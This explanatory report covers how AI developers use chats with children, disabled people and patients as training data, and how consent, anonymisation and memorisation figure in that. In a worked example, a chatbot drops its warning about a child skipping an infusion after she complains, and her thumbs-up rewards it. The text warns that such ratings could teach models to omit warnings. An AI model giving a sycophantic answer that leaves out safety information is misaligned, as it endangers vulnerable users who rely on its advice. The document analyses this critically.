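# Training AI on conversations with children, disabled people and patients: consent, anonymity and the cost of exclusion

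## How conversations with vulnerable users become training data

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, and developers train the model by adjusting them to improve the predictions. They train it first on huge quantities of text, much of it from the web, and then on examples and judgements of good conversation. Users supply part of this material. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users as a source alongside the public internet, business partners and human trainers. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six large US developers and found that all six appear to train on chats by default.

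An interaction log is the stored record of a person's exchanges with an AI system. It contains text and may also include voice recordings, images, uploaded files and ratings of answers. Some of the people in these logs are vulnerable users, meaning children, disabled people, patients or people in crisis who have a limited ability to consent or who would suffer unusually severe harm from exposure.

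### One conversation, from the keyboard to the weights

Suppose a 12-year-old called Ellie opens a chatbot on her mother's tablet, which is signed in to her mother's account. Ellie is invented, but the steps that follow are real. She types that she has Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, and that her next infusion falls on the day of the Year 7 play, in which she is the lighthouse keeper. She says her teacher, Mrs Okafor, wants a note, and asks if she could just skip one infusion. The chatbot replies with six paragraphs on the risks of missed doses. Ellie complains that this is too long and a bit scary, and asks what to tell her teacher. The chatbot then writes four sentences about the note and doesn't mention the infusion, and Ellie taps the thumbs-up.

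The exchange is stored under her mother's name. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy in its training pipelines for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. A Gemini user who has turned off activity saving, which keeps new chats out of training, still sends Google up to 24 hours of recent chat by giving feedback such as a thumbs-up.

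Software then strips out identifiers. OpenAI has published a small model for this, Privacy Filter, and uses a version of it internally. It marks text in eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. A tag replaces each marked passage, which removes Ellie's and Mrs Okafor's names. No category covers Ellie's Crohn's disease, her age, her school year or the lighthouse keeper, so these details stay in the text and anyone at the school would recognise her immediately.

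The filter finds about 98% of identifiers on a standard benchmark, but specialist text is harder. OpenAI reports that in one domain, extra training raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed identifiers and false alarms, from 54% to 96%. The company also warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and is "not an anonymization tool".

A developer could mask more. Microsoft's *You’re in control* lists "sensitive personal data" among the things the company removes before training, which might well include a diagnosis. But without the illness and the infusion, nobody can tell what a good answer to Ellie would have been. Microsoft also advises Copilot users not to enter data that might reveal their health status, but Ellie can't ask her question without doing so.

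What the filter did to her message is de-identification: removing or masking names and other listed identifiers, and leaving the rest.

Pseudonymisation means replacing someone's identity with a code that someone can still link back to the person. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) did something close to this with WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. It grouped the chats by hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the number that identifies an internet connection, and had 16,573 active user histories after filtering. The code stays the same from one chat to the next, so even without a name, Ellie's infusion, the play and a question about swimming club three weeks later would all land in one file, probably mixed up with her mother's tax questions.

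Anonymisation requires much more, because the data must change until no one reasonably likely to try can tell whom it concerns. A statistic such as "4% of 50,000 chats about missing school mention a long-term illness" would usually qualify. Anonymised data falls outside data protection law, as SCL's *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance* explains for the UK. Under the draft EU guidelines of July 2026, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). For example, Ellie's masked message might be anonymous for a contractor abroad but personal data for the company that still has her mother's account.

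Developers can't use every chat, so they next take a sample. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After a privacy and safety filter, software converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards prompts that are too similar to others. The team then adjusts the mix by region, language, conversation length, difficulty and a few other measures. Neither age nor disability is on the published list. The pruning should, if anything, favour Ellie, because it reduces thousands of near-identical homework questions to a handful, and few prompts resemble one about a lighthouse keeper with Crohn's disease. The later adjustment may cancel some of that advantage.

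People then read the chat. Meta's graders see the conversation so far and the latest response, and they answer set questions about the response's quality, rank alternatives, or rewrite it if it is bad. Google's reviewers do similar work. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside providers, but anything Ellie typed about herself is still in the text.

Nie and colleagues write that Meta's checks keep identifying information out of both grading and training. But *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that four people who graded Meta AI chats said they saw real names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies. King and colleagues add that the reporters on that story identified at least one user from chats the contractors had shared. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but allows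 them some personal information on personalisation projects. These reports don't link the contractors to the character chatbots, so the two accounts may both be accurate but describe different projects. Either way, a stranger grading chats can recognise Ellie.

Her chat can then enter training in several forms. In the simplest, a grader writes a better reply to her first question, and the model trains to reproduce it. Meta also has models write several replies to a real prompt, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score is high enough. Ellie's words remain in the training set as the prompt.

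A preference comparison pairs two replies and records which is better, and it doesn't need a grader. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, built comparisons from users' complaints. In WildChat, 26.5% of user messages try a request again and include some feedback, much like Ellie's "too long and a bit scary". The researchers had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory reply to address the complaint, then trained it to favour the rewrite over the original. They also had a model summarise each user's preferences from past chats, and trained on the summary too. This research used a public dataset and isn't evidence that Meta's products work this way, but it shows that a user can provide training data just by complaining about a reply.

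The remaining form is a reward signal. Developers train a separate reward model to score replies, and the scores then steer the chatbot. For a conversation x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, Meta's version minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred reply scores one point higher, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalty is about 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those two predictions to select training examples. In data of that kind Ellie's tap is a 1 where most replies have a 0.

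### When withdrawal stops working

A month later Ellie's mother finds the chat and deletes it. If the chat was with Anthropic's Claude, it disappears from the chat history immediately and from the company's storage systems within 30 days. Anthropic won't use it for future training, but it stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes an opt-out that covers new conversations. Once human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, because it is no longer connected to the account. Disconnecting the chat protects Ellie's identity from the reviewer, but it also prevents her mother from deleting the reviewed copy.

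Researchers use the term machine unlearning for removing data like Ellie's from a trained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for a strict standard, which compares the altered model with one retrained from scratch without the records to be forgotten. Because training involves chance, retraining can produce different models. Unlearning is exact if the altered model follows the same probability distribution as the retrained one. They write that this is rarely attainable for large models, and that most methods only approximate it.

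Many methods presented as unlearning do something easier, such as teaching the model to refuse. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deleting a record, suppressing an answer and removing the record's influence, and argues that each needs its own evidence. Training a chatbot to decline to discuss lighthouse keepers only suppresses an answer. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record, or one person's records, can change the result of a computation, but it has to be in place before training. It can limit Ellie's influence from the start, but it doesn't fulfil her mother's later request.

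### Children, disabled people and patients

King and colleagues note that children cannot legally consent to training on their data. A parent may be able to give proxy consent, which is permission on someone else's behalf, and the child can give assent, the agreement of a person who cannot give legally valid consent. The law usually draws the line by age, regardless of how much a particular child understands. Most disabled adults can decide about their data as well as anyone, but the way a company asks is often an obstacle. A screen reader may skip the consent pop-up, or someone with an intellectual disability may be given legal prose when they could have decided if asked in plain words. Patients may have full capacity one month and lose it the next. A man who understood the settings page in March may not understand it during a psychotic episode in April, when he may also type the most.

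Exposure also harms each group differently. Ellie has to face her classmates on Monday, and the record could follow her for seventy years. A disabled person may worry about an employer finding out, and unusual speech or spelling can identify someone even after every name has been removed. For patients, the context around the diagnosis often does the most harm. King and colleagues compare knowing that someone has HIV with knowing that they got it from injecting drugs, the kind of detail that comes out in a conversation but not on a form.

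These users also need different things from a model. Ellie needs it to use short sentences and urge her to ring the hospital before she skips anything. A blind user needs an accurate description of a photograph. Someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke needs voice recognition that works for them. A patient on eleven medicines needs a correct answer about how two of them interact.

These groups overlap, and often nobody knows who belongs to them. Ellie is a child and a patient, and her illness may legally count as a disability, though she may not realise it. The company's records list her as a 41-year-old woman. A developer that wanted to leave out every vulnerable user would first have to identify them by inferring age, illness and disability from what people write, which is itself a sensitive use of the logs.

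### Distribution shift in two directions

Distribution shift is a difference between the people or situations in a model's training data and those in its actual use. It can hurt Ellie simply because most of the training data came from other people. When Jin and colleagues looked at the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 59.8% favoured expert-level answers and 24.1% wanted answers a beginner could follow. 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone, and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. A model tuned to these users will tend to give a frightened 12-year-old a long, formal answer.

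Training on users' logs can also shift how the model behaves for everybody. Meta's twelfth version shows that this shift can go too far. Its reward model scored the new version's replies above the old one's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In a live test, the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the user traffic behind its reward model. That finding concerns users in general, but vulnerable users raise a more specific worry. Ellie gave a thumbs-up to the reply that left out the danger of skipping her infusion, and enough ratings like hers could teach a model to leave out warnings, for adults as well as children.

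### What the evidence has to settle

The masked version of Ellie's chat still mentions a school play, which might help someone re-identify her by linking the de-identified record to her name or to her other records. A trained model can also memorise particular examples, which others can sometimes recover from it. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of their training data, while Xu and colleagues write that models may memorise and reproduce personal information. Experiments can test how often this happens to a record as unusual as Ellie's.

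Consent must also come from someone entitled to give it. That might be Ellie, her mother or both, and her mother may not choose what Ellie would have chosen. Even with valid consent, it matters what the model learns from a child who rewards comforting answers.

If the company leaves Ellie out of the training data, her privacy is safer, but the next child with Crohn's disease may get the six paragraphs too. Asking permission solves only part of this problem, because people who agree to share their data differ from people who refuse. This difference, called consent bias, skews what a model learns. If the families of sick children refuse more often than others, their children will still be missing from the data.

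## What AI companies say they do with these conversations

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so most of what the public knows about whose chats go into it comes from the companies' own documents. King and colleagues at Stanford University read 28 of these documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

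The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links. If those documents were too general, they opened an account with the chatbot and collected the policies it linked to during sign-up and in the settings. They then sorted the passages by hand into categories such as what data the company collects, how long it keeps the data and who else receives it, and a second team member reviewed each person's work. Most of the categories came from California's consumer privacy law. The researchers didn't use language models for any of this because they didn't trust them to be accurate enough.

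The researchers had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices alone. At nearly every company, they found practices in help pages and product notices that the main policy didn't mention, so a parent who reads only that policy could easily miss what the company says about training.

The finding that all six companies appear to train on chats by default is firmer for some than for others. Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed the practice and let users opt out. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on the chats of people who had opted in, but it then switched to training unless people opt out. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that the company may review and keep interactions to improve its AI models. They list Amazon's default as "Not Specified" in their summary table.

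A policy like this shows what a company allows itself to do. By writing that it could train on chats, Meta reserves the right to do so, but nobody can tell from that sentence whether Ellie's chat was used to train a particular model. King and colleagues argue that a company is engaging in any practice it doesn't explicitly rule out. That's a reasonable guess about companies that are short of data. There is better evidence about Meta, because its engineers have published an account of training character chatbots on real users' conversations. For Amazon, the study has only the on-screen notice.

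A flat "we do not train on this" deserves more trust than a vague "may", because a company takes a legal risk if the denial is false. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, can hold companies to what they tell the public. Outsiders still can't check the claim, though, and the company can rewrite it.

### Which children the policies cover

King and colleagues also report that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. One of them, Google, trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, and in May 2025 it began letting children under 13 use Gemini. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI didn't explain how they handled minors' chats. The researchers inferred that all three train on these chats by default, because they accept users from the age of 13 and don't seem to treat minors differently from adults.

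Amazon may not belong in this group. According to the study's text, it accepts 13-year-olds, but according to the summary table, it refuses accounts to anyone under 18. If the table is right, the group has three companies rather than four.

The other two companies have rules meant to keep minors out of their training data. Anthropic accepted no users under 18, but it didn't verify anyone's age at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers and stated that it doesn't train Copilot on "[a]uthenticated users under the age of 18", meaning those who have signed in as themselves. Neither rule helps Ellie, who is using her mother's account. Microsoft would treat her as a 41-year-old woman, and Anthropic's rules are written as if no children use its service.

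Microsoft's exclusion of signed-in teenagers is also in tension with its own case for training on chats. It tells users that the more varied the conversations its models learn from, the better the models will understand and serve people. If that's true, leaving out these teenagers should make Copilot worse for teenagers, a drawback Microsoft has presumably decided is worth accepting.

### Teenagers on ChatGPT

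OpenAI has since confirmed that it can use teenagers' chats to improve its models, which the Stanford researchers had to infer. In September 2025 it launched parental controls that let a parent link their account to a teenager's and change some of its settings, including whether OpenAI can use the chats this way (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). That setting was still on by default in October 2026, and stays on until the parent turns it off, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

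The setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object to the name because they think it makes people feel guilty about switching the setting off.

Linking the accounts moves this choice from the teenager to the parent. The teenager has to accept the invitation and can see the settings afterwards, but can't change the ones the parent manages. A 15-year-old who doesn't want her chats used for training has to persuade her parent or unlink the accounts, which she can do at any time. If she unlinks them, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage her settings. OpenAI says that unlinking lifts a parent's block on its health features, but doesn't say what happens to the training setting.

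The parent also has to decide without seeing the teenager's conversations, because the controls give no access to them. This protects the teenager's privacy, but the parent can't know whether they are donating algebra homework or an account of self-harm. Whether the parent's decision counts as valid consent is a legal question.

Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it. OpenAI describes this as a choice to give feedback and mentions no exception for teenagers whose parents opted them out. If there is no exception, a thumbs-up from a child like Ellie could override her mother's choice for that conversation, probably without the child realizing it.

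In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. It adds safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, reminders to take a break, and tools that steer students away from copying answers. The announcement doesn't mention whether OpenAI trains models on teenagers' chats. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares the adult and teenage versions feature by feature. The comparison includes advertising, which OpenAI currently doesn't show to teenagers, but it doesn't include training.

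OpenAI's software estimates a user's age from the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is, according to the company's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Protecting children this way means analysing adults' behaviour too. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, they can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or age estimate.

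The opposite mistake, taking a teenager for an adult, is harder to correct because the teenager has little reason to complain. OpenAI may later change its prediction and move the account to the teenage version, but it doesn't promise to remove the chats it collected in the meantime from its training data.

At OpenAI, the training default is the same for adults and teenagers, so a teenager misclassified as an adult mainly loses the content safeguards. At a company like Microsoft, which excludes teenagers from training, the same mistake would determine whether their chats are used.

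There is a little outside evidence on how such controls work. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the Family Online Safety Institute tested OpenAI's parental controls in November 2025 with a simulated teenager's account. The institute found weaknesses in how the controls established age, and delays before settings took effect. The test predates the teenage version, but OpenAI still warns that some changes may not take effect immediately, or may apply only to new conversations.

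The table compares OpenAI's terms from late 2026 with the other companies' terms as King and colleagues recorded them in 2025, so some of the differences may no longer exist.

| Chatbot | Terms as of | Adults' chats | Under-18s' chats | Personal details before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | May 2025 | Appears to train; no clear opt-out | No stated rule; unclear whether under-18s may join | No stated removal |
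| Anthropic Claude | September 2025 | Trains unless the user opts out | No accounts for under-18s; no age check at sign-up | May de-identify |
| Google Gemini | May 2025 | Trains by default; opt-out available | Trains on 13- to 18-year-olds who opt in | No stated removal |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | Trains by default; no clear opt-out | No stated rule; accepts users from 13 | No stated removal |
| Microsoft Copilot | May 2025 | Trains unless the user opts out | Excludes under-18s who are signed in | Removes names, contact details and "sensitive personal data" |
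| OpenAI ChatGPT | Late 2026 | Trains unless the user opts out | Same default; a linked parent can turn it off | Takes steps to reduce personal information |

### Health records, and the chats about them

OpenAI's promises about patients have changed within a year. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space where people could ask health questions and connect their medical records. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products. In June the company's help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, extended the promise to files and memories, although one answer on the page included the words "by default". In July, when OpenAI brought a Health section to adults across the US, the promise still covered conversations that draw on health data, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's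 Apple Health Integration Now Rolling Out to U.S. Users* (2026).

The terms had changed by 19 November. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) still rules out training on the records themselves, but it now allows OpenAI to use conversations that refer to those records, "and content derived from it", to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

OpenAI keeps connected medical records out of training, but not necessarily conversations about them. Suppose a patient connects a hospital account containing two blood tests and asks why her inflammation marker has doubled since March. ChatGPT answers with both figures and an explanation. If her training setting is on, OpenAI can train on that exchange, including the figures and anything she says about what they mean for her. OpenAI's Privacy Filter might remove the dates, but it has no category for lab results.

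OpenAI's stated reason is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". This is a serious argument, because a model that never learns from patients' questions about their results may well keep answering them badly. The change in the product may also have played a part. In June, health chats and memories were kept separate from others, which made them easy to exclude. By November, Health was a plugin for ChatGPT, and conversations that used it could create memories for later chats. It is unclear from the notice whether conversations held under the earlier promise remain excluded.

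Eligible teenagers in the US can now connect their medical records too, though some healthcare providers require a parent's permission or don't allow it at all. Health is on by default for these teenagers. Given the training default, a 15-year-old who connects her records and changes no settings may be supplying chats about them for training. OpenAI may have another safeguard for her, but its health notice and guide to parental controls don't mention one. If a parent turns Health off, OpenAI deletes the connected data, but the existing chats remain.

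None of these promises ever covered people who type a health question into an ordinary chat, as Ellie did, or the many who use ChatGPT as a therapist. OpenAI also points out that HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, doesn't apply to its consumer health product.

OpenAI doesn't train on chats in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its version for medical organisations, unless the organisation chooses to share them. King and colleagues found in 2025 that AI companies typically leave business customers' chats out of training, while consumers have to opt out, if they can. By default, then, OpenAI can train on what Ellie tells ChatGPT about her case at home, but not on what her consultant tells it in a hospital workspace.

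### The people who read the chats

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies (Cox, 2026). The article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for the work.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before the chats reach them. But the company acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. It also concedes that its Privacy Filter can mask too little when a passage offers little context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A child might send short, fragmentary messages that offer little context.

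Constantin adds that reviewers can see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used it for before and where they may live. Removing a name from one message protects the user much less if the reviewer can also read this summary. In Ellie's case the summary would mostly describe her mother, and a neighbour could recognise the family from a town, a job and a daughter with Crohn's disease.

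Vulnerable users might also welcome one purpose of the reading. The documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less ready to flatter and agree) and to stop presenting itself as human. Ellie gave a thumbs-up to the reply that dropped the warning about her infusion. A careful reader could mark that reply down, but a system that learned only from her thumbs-up could not.

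OpenAI has disclosed that people may review chats, but most of its users may still be unaware of it. King and colleagues found human review mentioned in its documents in May 2025, before 404 Media asked the company where it informs people. OpenAI didn't answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. On its consumer data page, as of December 2026, OpenAI says staff and outside service providers may read chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out, and it asks people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

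Anthropic has confirmed that people review some chats too, and told reporters that it removes account identifiers first. Constantin says this applies to users who switch the training setting on, which is hard to reconcile with King and colleagues' finding that Anthropic now trains on chats unless people opt out. 404 Media's *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* reports, again from internal documents, that contractors review Copilot users' prompts and uploaded images. Microsoft had promised to blur faces in images it uses for training, but that promise doesn't necessarily cover what contractors see beforehand.

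OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already de-identified and separated from the account, so deleting a chat may come too late to stop the company from using it.

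## Theory: why unusual records are hard to hide and useful to learn from

OpenAI and Google keep some chats after disconnecting them from the user's account. How well this hides the user depends on how many other people fit the details that remain in the text.

### Counting the people who fit

Suppose two masked chats come from a city of 500,000 people. In one, an adult mentions that she is a woman, has a dog and works in a hospital. In the other, Ellie mentions her age, her school and her port, a small device under the skin of her chest through which she gets her infusions. The table uses invented shares.

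| Chat | Detail | Share of people with it | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital worker | Is a woman | 1/2 | 250,000 |
| Hospital worker | Has a dog | 1/5 | 50,000 |
| Hospital worker | Works in a hospital | 1/20 | 2,500 |
| Ellie | Is 12 | 1/80 | 6,250 |
| Ellie | Goes to her school | 1/20 | about 312 |
| Ellie | Has a port | 1/500 | about 0.6 |

Each row multiplies the number of people left by the next share. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) writes this as k = n × p, where n is the population, p is the probability that someone in it has all the traits, and k is the expected number of people who match.

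The figure of 0.6 people is an expected number, calculated without assuming that Ellie exists. About 311 other children share her age and school, and each has a 1-in-500 chance of having a port, so there is about a 54% chance that Ellie is the only match. If she isn't, anyone looking for her probably has only two or three children to choose between.

One rare detail can narrow the search for a person more than several common ones combined. An outsider gains one bit of information each time the number of candidates is halved, and picking one person out of 500,000 takes about 19 bits. Ellie's port alone supplies 9 bits, more than the 7.6 bits from the hospital worker's three details together.

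The multiplication assumes that the traits are independent, so that having one doesn't make another more or less likely. The 1/20 for the school can be used if it is a share of the city's 12-year-olds. But the 1/500 for the port is a share of the whole city, and most people with ports might be adults having chemotherapy. If only one 12-year-old in 5,000 has a port, k falls to 0.06. If Ellie's school has a unit for chronically ill children and one pupil in 50 has a port, k rises to 6.

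Many conditions occur together, so more people share them than multiplying their separate rates would suggest. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who mentions being autistic and having social anxiety. A language model they tested used a 10% rate of social anxiety, but they put the rate among autistic people at 50%, so the model's estimate of k was five times too low. Such errors make disabled people and patients look easier to find than they are. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, accept the same bias in their own estimates because it errs on the side of caution.

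Zheng and colleagues point out that even k = 1 means only that someone who already knows the user's circumstances, such as a friend, could name them, not that anyone on the internet could. Ellie has more to fear from a classmate than from a stranger in another country, unless the stranger has a list of children with ports. Experiments are needed to measure how often strangers succeed.

A long chat history can make ordinary people identifiable too. Suppose a code links the hospital worker's chats, and they reveal five more independent details, each true of one person in ten. The expected number of the 2,500 candidates who would match all five by chance is 0.025, so she is almost certainly the only match.

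### Why k-anonymity suits tables

The standard remedy for tables is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on its quasi-identifiers, the traits that outsiders might know and combine to identify someone. With k = 5, a hospital could change the age "12" to "10 to 14" and replace each school with its district until every combination appeared at least five times. It could leave the diagnosis unchanged, assuming outsiders don't know it. But if all five matching children had Crohn's disease, anyone who knew that Ellie was among them would learn her diagnosis.

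The hospital has to know which columns are quasi-identifiers, as *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity* (2013) explains, and there can't be many of them. Each extra one splits the table into smaller groups, so the hospital has to blur the values further. In *(k,ε)-Anonymity* (2017), adding height as a quasi-identifier noticeably reduced the detail left in the other columns.

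Conversations aren't divided into columns like a table, and any phrase might identify someone, as the mention of a lighthouse keeper does. Li and colleagues collected 166 real chatbot queries in which people disclosed something about themselves. Software that looks for names, emails and similar identifiers found nothing to remove in some of these queries.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found the same problem in the film ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers. They argued that nobody can tell in advance which details an outsider will have, because that varies from person to person. For the vast majority of subscribers, the dataset contained no similar record. Deleting the rare films wouldn't have solved this, because unpopular items together make up most of the entries in data of this kind.

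A developer might have to reduce Ellie's chat to "a child asks about missing a treatment" to make it match four others. That would protect her, but a model could learn almost nothing from it about how to answer her.

### What a learner loses by ignoring one-off cases

Data with many rare kinds of case is called long-tailed. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argued that a model trained on such data has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible.

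Suppose a developer has 50,000 chats, and only Ellie's is from a child who wants to skip an infusion. Such chats might occur about once in every 50,000, in which case more children will ask the same thing and the model should learn from hers. Or they might occur once in 50 million, and learning from hers would be almost pointless. The developer can't tell which from a single example. If the developer ignores every one-off, the model will fail on all the kinds of case that do recur, which together make up a significant share of long-tailed data.

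Feldman's definition of memorisation compares two training runs, one with the example and one without it. If the model handles Ellie's case correctly 95% of the time after training on her chat, but only 20% otherwise, her example has a memorisation score of 0.75. The score measures how much the right answer depends on her record, not whether the model can repeat her words.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on ignoring one-offs:

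error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is how often a kind of case occurs, and E is the average over the frequencies a kind might have. The chance of seeing a kind exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear once.

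Feldman calculated this for 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds of case, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples were the only one of their kind. With ten possible answers, the best possible error rate was about 15%, and a model that failed to fit these single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

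The theorem is false as stated. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) noticed in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* that τ depends only on how often the case itself appears, although the counts of the other cases also carry information about its frequency. In their smallest counterexample, with three kinds of case and three training examples, τ is 0.3317 and the true cost is 0.3302. They also constructed problems where τ is about 1,235 times too high with 32 examples, and the ratio keeps growing exponentially, so no constant factor can correct it.

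These problems are contrived, since the frequencies change with the size of the dataset and the model errs only in an increasingly rare situation. Assylbekov and Takhanov also prove a correct version:

extra error ≥ sum, over the cases seen in training, of q × (probability that the model gets the case wrong)

Here q is the expected frequency of that particular case, given the whole dataset. It is always above zero, so ignoring a correctly labelled example always increases the expected error. The size of that increase on realistic long-tailed data is again an open question, and Feldman's figure of 7 points is currently unproven.

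Both versions assume that the same kinds of case appear in use as in training, that every case of a kind has the same right answer, and that learning from one example helps with others of its kind. Excluding examples does much harm only if the rest of the data doesn't supply the answer, which is the most doubtful assumption for a chatbot. A model trained on hospital leaflets about missed infusions can learn from them that skipping one is risky, but it may still need chats like Ellie's to learn how a 12-year-old raises the subject and what she will actually read.

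An experiment with images fits the general argument. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) blocked memorisation in a model trained on a photo collection with deliberately few examples of some classes. The model failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Its accuracy on larger classes improved only some of the time.

Feldman's theorem covers only memorising answers. Later theory, reviewed in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026), shows that for some natural problems, every sufficiently accurate learner must retain nearly everything in many of its examples, including parts irrelevant to the task. If chatbots face problems like these, a model might retain the detail about the lighthouse keeper along with the one about the infusion. The same review warns against reading the need for memorisation too broadly.

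### Protecting a conversation or a person

Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the usual definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

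Pr[training on D gives a result in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a result in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual training method calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set size, and adds random noise to the total.

Suppose a model trained without Ellie's chat has a 1% chance of linking the school's lighthouse keeper to Crohn's disease. If each conversation counts as one record, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding her chat can raise that chance to at most 2.7%.

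But Ellie may have 40 conversations. If they are removed one at a time, each removal can change the probability by a factor of e, so the bound for all 40 is e⁴⁰, or about 235 quadrillion. The definition also limits how fast the chance of the opposite result can fall, but even five conversations would allow the chance of making the link to rise from 1% to 83%. Under the general formula in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021), with ε = 1 and 40 conversations, the allowance δ also grows by a factor of more than 100 quadrillion.

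This bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict how much will leak. Ellie's chats about fractions probably reveal nothing about her illness, and *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that bounds of this general kind are usually loose. But a developer that only protects conversations individually can't promise Ellie much privacy if she mentions Crohn's disease in all 40 of hers.

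The people who write most get the weakest privacy guarantee. Chua and colleagues used a collection of company emails in which the median sender had 2 messages and the most prolific had 5,049. They say patients and chatbot users may also contribute many records. Someone who messages a chatbot all night during a mental health crisis could lose much of their protection in a week.

Person-level protection fixes this by counting everything one person contributed as one record. D and D′ now differ by that whole record, so the factor is e^ε whether Ellie has one conversation or 40. In practice, a "person" is likely to be an account. Ellie and her mother would count as one person when they both use her mother's account, but anything Ellie typed on a school account would count as someone else's.

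### Why small groups pay more for privacy

Person-level protection takes more noise than record-level protection because it has to hide all of a person's records, not just one. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* explains that if a person can contribute up to K records, a simple count needs K times as much noise for the same guarantee.

If a developer counts chats that mention a port, and twelve children have written three each, the true count is 36. Protecting single conversations at ε = 1 adds a typical error of about 1, which hardly matters. Protecting each person, who may have up to 40 chats, adds a typical error of about 40, which makes the count useless. In a count of 30,000 chats about fractions, an error of 40 would be about 0.1%.

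Training is more complicated than counting, but it has the same problem. Private training adds as much noise for a small group as for a large one, but the small group's examples have less combined influence on the weights. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) found that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups and groups with relatively complex data.

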